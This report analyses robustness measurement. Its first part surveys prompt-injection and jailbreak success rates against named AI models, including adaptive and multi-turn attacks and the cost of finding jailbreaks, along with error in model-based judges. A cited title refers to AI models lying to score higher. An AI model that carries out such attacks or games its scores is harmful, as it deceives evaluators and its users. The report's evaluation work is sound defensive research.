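The setting can matter as much as the model. With added safeguards, the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 in the graphical interface was still 57.1% within 200 attempts, while in a restricted coding environment all 200 attempts failed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios when Opus 5 controlled a web browser with safeguards on. Without safeguards the rate was 3.7%, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). It is too early to call the problem solved, because by the rule of thumb for tests with no failures,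 129 clean scenarios are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

It also matters whether the attacker adapts. The Opus 5 results within 15 attempts come from a test by the security company Gray Swan that used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks seem to be a fixed collection, and someone targeting Opus 5 could improve on them. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, a language model that observes each response and adapts its next attempt. *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attempts. In a copy of a public arena where people compete to attack agents, GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in a small share.

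The 0.05% attack success rate makes the model look more robust than it is, because OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks. In the Gray Swan test that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded against the same GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.05% each would give only a 0.75% chance of success. The tests used different types of attack, so training isn't the only possible reason for the gap. But as with ImageNet-C, a good result on familiar perturbations is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar ones.

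Attack success rates differ widely between developers in independent tests. Gray Swan has since published a tracker that includes newer models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

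Cisco, which sells security products, compared single messages with conversations in which the attacker adapts after each reply. It tested 15 models with 30,090 single messages and 1,456 conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single message | Adaptive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
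| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The ranking changes, and so can the result for a single model. Turning on reasoning cut the conversation rate for Grok 4.1 Fast to 43.5%. Cisco's head of AI threat research told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), that single-message scores describe situations attackers don't use. The Nova result, though, casts doubt on the comparison itself. An attacker who may continue a conversation may also stop after one message, so a thorough conversational attack can't do worse than a single-message one on the same requests. Either the requests differed or the attacker missed weaknesses that single messages had exposed. The tests also averaged only about 97 conversations per model,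 so most of these rates have a margin of error of seven to ten percentage points.

The nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much it costs to find a working jailbreak (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert-guided ones worked. Finding one that worked cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. More than $14,200 of searching found no working jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

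FAR.AI counted an attack only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area, such as biological weapons. A model with a count of zero may therefore still have complied with some of the requests. FAR.AI calls the standard a floor, since the attacks combine techniques already public.

### When the judge is wrong

A safety test can involve thousands of replies, and people are too expensive to read them all. Testers often have another language model judge whether each reply breaks the rules. If F is the true share of failures, m the share of real failures that the judge misses and a the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags, then:

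measured failure rate = F(1 − m) + (1 − F)a

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time, and the judge misses 10% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable replies. The measured failure rate is 4.7%, and most of the apparent failures are the judge's mistakes. If the model failed half the time, the measured rate would be 46.5%, which is slightly too low. Judge error therefore distorts the failure rates of the safest models most, proportionally.

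Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, independently each time, a model that never fails has a 63% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend that testers check apparently successful attacks by hand, especially when an attack makes many attempts.

A judge can also be biased towards one model over another. Beyer and colleagues had two widely used judges rate 5.3 million replies. Attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, even though the models in that comparison were all versions of the same one. Differences this large could easily reverse a ranking.

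A tester who knows both error rates can correct the result:

F = (measured failure rate − a) ÷ (1 − m − a)

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of m and a. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence. If the judge wrongly flags 3 of 100 acceptable replies, its true false-alarm rate could be from 1% to 8.5%. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of 80%, but not 2% from 3%.

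### Are safety evaluations too noisy to compare?

Beyer and colleagues argue that judge error is one of several problems that can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Many tests use 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some use as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

Small differences in setup add error that confidence intervals don't include. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B with several reasonable configurations, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. The rate fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. Researchers also give attacks different amounts of computing time, so a weak attack given more time can look better than a strong one given less.

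They propose larger sets of requests, standard settings, equal budgets, several judges and several sampled replies per request. They also give arguments against some of these changes. A single attack can take hundreds of thousands of queries per request, so larger tests would exclude researchers with little money. Fifty requests are enough to show that an attack nearly always succeeds. Image generation also advanced quickly despite poor standard measures of quality.

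The criticism is convincing for small differences and for figures from separate publications, but much less so for large differences within one test. No plausible combination of sampling error and judge bias would turn Nemotron's 94.3% into Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3%. The 0.2-point difference between Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.5%, gives a buyer no reason to choose one over the other. More requests would reduce sampling error but not judge bias, so a test with a biased judge would give a more precise wrong answer. Testers can avoid using a judge if a program can check the rule, such as by checking whether money left an account.

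## How can a single robustness figure hide adversarial weakness?

Running all five kinds of test produces five results, but buyers, managers and leaderboard compilers often want a single figure. The simplest way to get one is to average the five, which lets good results on ordinary disturbances offset a failure against adversarial inputs.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose a company is choosing between two image classifiers:

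| Kind of test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 96% | 78% |
| Corruption | 90% | 74% |
| Missing data | 88% | 72% |
| Distribution shift | 86% | 71% |
| Adversarial inputs | 5% | 70% |
| Average | 73% | 73% |

(The figures for distribution shift are accuracy ratios.)

System A would be better for counting animals in a nature reserve, where nobody has a reason to attack it. System B would be better for blocking banned images on a website, because people will try to get past the filter. The average would not help the company choose between them for either job.

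The tie depends entirely on the weights. On the four ordinary kinds alone, A averages 90% and B averages 73.75%. If adversarial inputs get a weight of w and the other four kinds share the rest equally, the scores in percent are:

- System A: 90 − 85w
- System B: 73.75 − 3.75w

The two scores are equal when w is 0.2. A scores higher if the weight is smaller, and B if it is larger. The company has no evidence that 0.2 is the right weight for its purposes. The weight is 0.2 only because the list has five entries. If the tester split corruption into blur and weather, with the same survival rates for both, each of the six entries would have a weight of one-sixth. A would then score 75.8% and B 73.2%.

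### Pooling the tests

A tester can also pool all the individual tests and calculate one survival rate. Attacks take much more computing time than random noise, so there will probably be far fewer of them. Suppose the tester puts system A through 9,900 ordinary tests, of which it survives 90%, and 100 adversarial ones, of which it survives 5%:

(8,910 + 5) ÷ 10,000 = 89.15%

The developers then improve the system so that it survives 70% of the attacks. The 65 additional survivors raise the pooled rate by 0.65 percentage points, to 89.80%. If the tester used new photographs for the second round, the margin of error for the difference would be about 0.8 points, so a reader of the pooled figures couldn't distinguish the improvement from chance. The improvement is clear in the adversarial tests alone, where the number of survivors rises from 5 to 70.

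Pooling also breaks the tie between the two systems. With the same numbers of tests, B scores 73.7%, more than 15 percentage points below the original version of A. Calculating a rate for each kind of perturbation before averaging removes the effect of the test counts, but the tester still has to choose the weights.

### Estimates mixed with upper limits

An average over all five kinds of perturbation also mixes estimates of typical performance with the adversarial rate, which is only an upper limit on worst-case survival.

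If someone later invents an attack that defeats both systems on every photograph, A's average will fall only from 73% to 72%, but B's will fall from 73% to 59%. So although the two systems have the same score, A's true average is between 72% and 73%, while B's could be anywhere from 59% to 73%, ignoring sampling error.

A weak attack inflates the average in the same way. If the tester had used a quick single-step attack that A survived 60% of the time, A's average would have been 84% instead of 73%. Readers can question the adversarial result only if it is reported separately, with the name of the attack. A developer who wants a high average also has a reason to choose the weakest attack available.

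### Attackers don't choose inputs at random

A single robustness figure can hide adversarial weakness if it weights each kind of disturbance by how often it occurs. This may seem fairer than equal weighting, but if attacks are rare, they would have almost no influence on the result. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), a comparison of image classifiers, lists the frequency of adversarial noise as low and that of natural noise as high, though it doesn't use these frequencies as weights.

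Natural faults can be weighted by how often they occur because their frequency doesn't depend on whether the system fails. Fog doesn't become more common because a camera fails in it, but attackers repeat the attacks that work.

Suppose system A checks a million images a day for a website. Attackers send 100 of them, and the rest have ordinary disturbances. With 5% adversarial survival, 95 of the attacks succeed, but attacks make up only 0.01% of the images, so they lower the overall survival rate from 90% to 89.99%. If this success encourages the attackers to send 10,000 of the million images, 9,500 get through, and the overall rate is still 89.15%.

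A frequency also leaves out the cost of each failure. If an ordinary mistake costs one cent and a successful attack costs €100, the roughly 100,000 ordinary mistakes on the first day cost €1,000 and the 95 successful attacks cost €9,500. Attacks caused about 90% of the cost, although they made up only 0.01% of the images. A company could reasonably use expected cost as its single figure, but it would have to estimate the number of attacks, which depends partly on how well the system resists them.

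### What published averages include

Two aggregate scores published in 2026 leave attacks out altogether.

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents a program that tests combinations of perturbations, such as blur with bright light. The user chooses the perturbations and their severity levels. Three perturbations at six levels each, including zero, give 6³ = 216 combinations. The program calculates robust accuracy, not a survival rate, for each combination, and the aggregate score is the plain average of these results.

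One of the 216 combinations is the clean test, 15 contain one perturbation, 75 contain two and 125 contain all three. Photographs with all three perturbations therefore make up 58% of the score, however rare they are in practice. To save computing time, the program measures only the 91 combinations with at most two perturbations and uses a second model to predict the other 125. The predictions were fairly good overall, but where all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, the predicted average was off by up to 11 percentage points.

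The models Arif and colleagues tested include a WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench with 94.7% clean accuracy. It appears to be the undefended classifier that scores 0.00% under AutoAttack on that leaderboard. A TestifAI score can't reflect this weakness because it averages only tests of shot noise, brightness, compression and contrast. Adding an attack as a 217th test would hardly help. An average of 80% over the first 216 tests would fall only to 79.6%, even if the model misclassified every attacked photograph.

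Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't apply to gradient-based attacks, which have no natural set of severity levels. Their program can report on part of the range, such as all combinations with heavy zoom, so users don't have to rely on the overall average.

Cenacchi (2026), in *Sparse-by-Design Cross-Modality Prediction*, uses an average called Rob µ to compare models for tables, text and networks of linked items. It covers several training runs of each model and 12 test conditions:

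- missing values, at 10%, 30% and 50%
- Gaussian noise, at 5%, 10% and 20% of each feature's standard deviation
- rounding to 8, 6 and 4 bits, which makes the values less precise
- removal of continuous blocks, covering 10%, 20% and 30% of the data

The 12 conditions have equal weight, and six of them remove data, so missing data gets half the total weight. Noise gets a quarter, and rounding, a form of corruption, gets the other quarter. With these weights, the survival rates of systems A and B would average 90.5% and 74.0%. A's 5% survival rate against attackers would not affect its score.

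Cenacchi also reports "Worst", the lowest score that any training run gets on unperturbed test data. Cenacchi specifies that it doesn't measure robustness to shift, but a reader who sees "Worst" next to "Rob µ" in a table could easily mistake it for worst-case robustness.

### Three alternatives

The simplest alternative to a single figure is a profile, which gives a separate result for each kind of perturbation. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) treat adversarial vulnerability and robustness as separate subjects in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance. They advise testers to always report performance on clean and adversarial inputs, along with the attack success rate.

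Tang and colleagues ranked 49 similarly trained network designs separately for each kind of disturbance. ResNeXt-101 came first on clean photographs and on ImageNet-C, while ViTAE-S came first under AutoAttack. None of the five best designs on ImageNet-C was among the five best under AutoAttack. EfficientNet-B4 came first when the test introduced small differences in how software decodes and resizes a picture. A single combined ranking would have hidden these differences between designs. The models are from 2021 or earlier, so the rankings themselves are out of date.

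A second option is to report the minimum, the lowest rate in the profile. It is 5% for system A and 70% for B, which makes A's weakness obvious. The minimum suits uses in which any one weakness rules a system out, but it has several drawbacks:

- It ignores everything except the lowest result. A system that survives only 5% of every kind of test gets the same score as A.
- A single impossible test, such as blur that removes the whole picture, gives every system a score near zero.
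- It counts attacks even where none are likely, so it would rule out A for the nature reserve.

The third option is joint survival, which AutoAttack uses to combine its four attacks. A tester can apply it across different kinds of perturbation too, and it still can't exceed the lowest individual rate. Distribution shift has to stay out of the calculation, since its test uses different photographs. For the other four kinds, the result depends on how far the failures overlap:

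| How failures overlap | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 5% | 70% |
| As if they were independent | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| As little as possible | 0% | 0% |

B's joint survival could be anywhere from zero to 70%, so the tester has to count it from the results for each photograph. It is a demanding measure, and adding tests can lower it but never raise it. It is useful when a system will meet all these conditions over time and has to handle the same input correctly in each.

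The independent figures in the table come from multiplying survival rates. Multiplying robust accuracies, as Arif and colleagues do in one illustration, gives a result that is too low unless clean accuracy is close to 100%. Suppose a model has 80% clean accuracy, and neither blur nor brightness affects its answers. Its accuracy would be 80% under either disturbance or both together, but multiplying 80% by 80% gives 64%, because this counts the model's original mistakes twice.

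Joint survival also doesn't measure what happens when disturbances occur together. A photograph may survive fog in one test and blur in another but fail when it is both foggy and blurred. TestifAI tests disturbances in combination to detect such failures, which separate tests can't do.

### When one figure is enough

A single figure is useful to a company that has 50 candidate models and can't study 50 profiles in detail. Managers who receive five numbers will probably combine them in their heads anyway, and publishing a set of weights at least lets other people see and criticise how the numbers are combined.

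An average is safe for ranking two systems when one does at least as well as the other on every kind of test, because any weights then give the same order or a tie. The weights can reverse the order only when each system does better than the other on some kind of test, as with A and B.

An average can also be a real estimate if the disturbances are natural and their frequencies are known. Suppose records from the nature reserve show that 50% of disturbed photographs are noisy, 30% are foggy and 20% are partly covered by leaves. If the tests used similar severities, the expected survival rates are:

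- System A: 0.5 × 96% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.2 × 88% = 92.6%
- System B: 0.5 × 78% + 0.3 × 74% + 0.2 × 72% = 75.6%

These figures are useful as long as the cameras and the weather stay much the same and nobody attacks the system. Mean corruption error is less well justified, because it gives 15 corruptions equal weight whether or not they are equally common, but it doesn't mix them with attacks.

Developers can also use a single figure to catch regressions, by rerunning a fixed set of tests on each new version and investigating if the average falls. But a gain on noise can offset a loss against attacks and leave the average unchanged.

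For most purchases, a minimum survival rate for each relevant kind of perturbation works better than one pass mark for the average, because it prevents success in fog from making up for failure against attackers. If the website requires at least 60% survival on every kind, A fails and B passes. The company can then rank the systems that pass by their expected survival under natural faults.

### What the AI Act requires

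The European Union's AI Act also treats faults and attacks separately. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and medical devices. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, in a version from before the amendment of July 2026, includes these requirements:

- Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life.
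- Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how it was measured.
- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment.
- Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses in the system. Where appropriate, this includes measures against adversarial examples.

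Noise, corruption and missing data fall under paragraph 4, and adversarial inputs fall under paragraph 5. Distribution shift is harder to place, but it seems to fall under paragraph 1, which requires consistent performance. Nothing in the article lets a company offset a poor result under paragraph 5 with a good one under paragraph 4, so system A's 73% average would be weak evidence that the system complies.

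Paragraph 3 mentions only accuracy, but *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists a separate duty under the Act's Article 13 and Annex IV to give information about robustness and cybersecurity, such as metrics, together with their limitations.

These requirements don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the 2 August 2026 start date for stand-alone high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

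### Are the Act's terms too vague?

Article 15 doesn't set a survival rate, a severity or a perturbation budget. Tamponi and colleagues criticise it for setting general objectives without metrics or acceptable thresholds. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal problems and shortcomings in the provisions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) shows the practical difficulty, since its compliance questions for hiring systems include what threshold counts as an appropriate level of accuracy.

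Writers also use "robustness" differently when they discuss Article 15. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) defines it, in a passage on misuse, as a system's ability to keep working as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to get around its safeguards, and discusses non-adversarial robustness elsewhere. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups data drift, adversarial attacks and faulty components together, but lists separate methods for testing them, such as drift detection and deliberately causing faults. Two companies could therefore both claim "robustness under Article 15" after running entirely different tests.

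Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical studies that show how a single robustness figure could hide adversarial weakness. One tested a kidney cancer classifier with six adversarial attacks, and the other tested a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a different country. Both reported AUC before and after the change. Either study would satisfy a rule that required only AUC "before and after perturbation", even though they tested different changes and the second included no attacks.

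Some vagueness is unavoidable in a law that covers both hiring software and medical devices. A legal minimum of 80% survival would mean little without a specified perturbation and severity, and the right choices differ between products. The Act leaves the details to technical standards, and companies that follow the official European ones are presumed to comply. Tamponi and colleagues want separate standards for particular fields, built on a common core. They report that the Commission's research centre prefers a small number of general standards, which would be easier to maintain. Even a general standard could require a separate result for each kind of perturbation, with the settings used, and leave each field to set its own pass marks.

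The main international standards on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers only neural networks. According to Tamponi and colleagues in late 2025, Part 1 gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods, Part 2 covers formal methods, and a planned Part 3 would cover adversarial robustness and distribution shift. Part 3 would fill an important gap, but covering both subjects in one document makes it even more important to report adversarial and distribution-shift results separately.

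The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a separate taxonomy for adversarial machine learning. It classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and covers poisoning and privacy attacks as well as misleading inputs. Testers can use it to describe a threat model, but it doesn't set a pass mark or cover accidental faults such as sensor noise.

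### A specimen report

A tester could report system A's results as follows. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Image classifier A, version 2.1, with 16 categories |
| Intended use | Sorting photographs from the owner's cameras |
| Clean accuracy | 900 of 1,000 photographs, or 90.0% (95% interval: 88.0% to 91.7%) |
| Label check | Two people checked 100 altered photographs from each test and found no changed labels |

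| Test | Main setting | Survivors | Result (95% interval) | Results at other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 864 of 900 | 96.0% (94.5% to 97.1%) | 99% at σ = 0.05, 84% at σ = 0.2 |
| Corruption | Simulated fog, level 3 of 5 | 810 of 900 | 90.0% (87.9% to 91.8%) | 97% at level 1, 61% at level 5 |
| Missing data | Grey square over 20% of the picture, placed at random | 792 of 900 | 88.0% (85.7% to 90.0%) | 95% with 10% covered, 66% with 40% covered |
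| Distribution shift | 1,000 photographs from a second site, with the same mix of categories | Not applicable | Accuracy ratio of 86.0% (82.7% to 89.5%), from 77.4% ÷ 90.0% | Not tested |
| Adversarial inputs | L∞ budget of 4/255 | 45 of 900 | Upper limit of 5.0% (3.8% to 6.6%) | Upper limits of 31% at 2/255 and 0% at 8/255 |

- Threat model: The attacker has full access to the classifier and succeeds by causing any wrong answer.
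- Attacks used: AutoAttack, then an adaptive attack designed for this classifier. A photograph survives only if both fail.
- Joint survival: 41 of the 900 photographs (4.6%) survived the noise, fog, missing-data and adversarial tests at their main settings.
- Overall average: Not reported, because the owner has no basis for weighting attacks against natural faults.
- Restriction on use: Do not use this classifier where someone could gain from a wrong answer, unless a separate safeguard checks its decisions.
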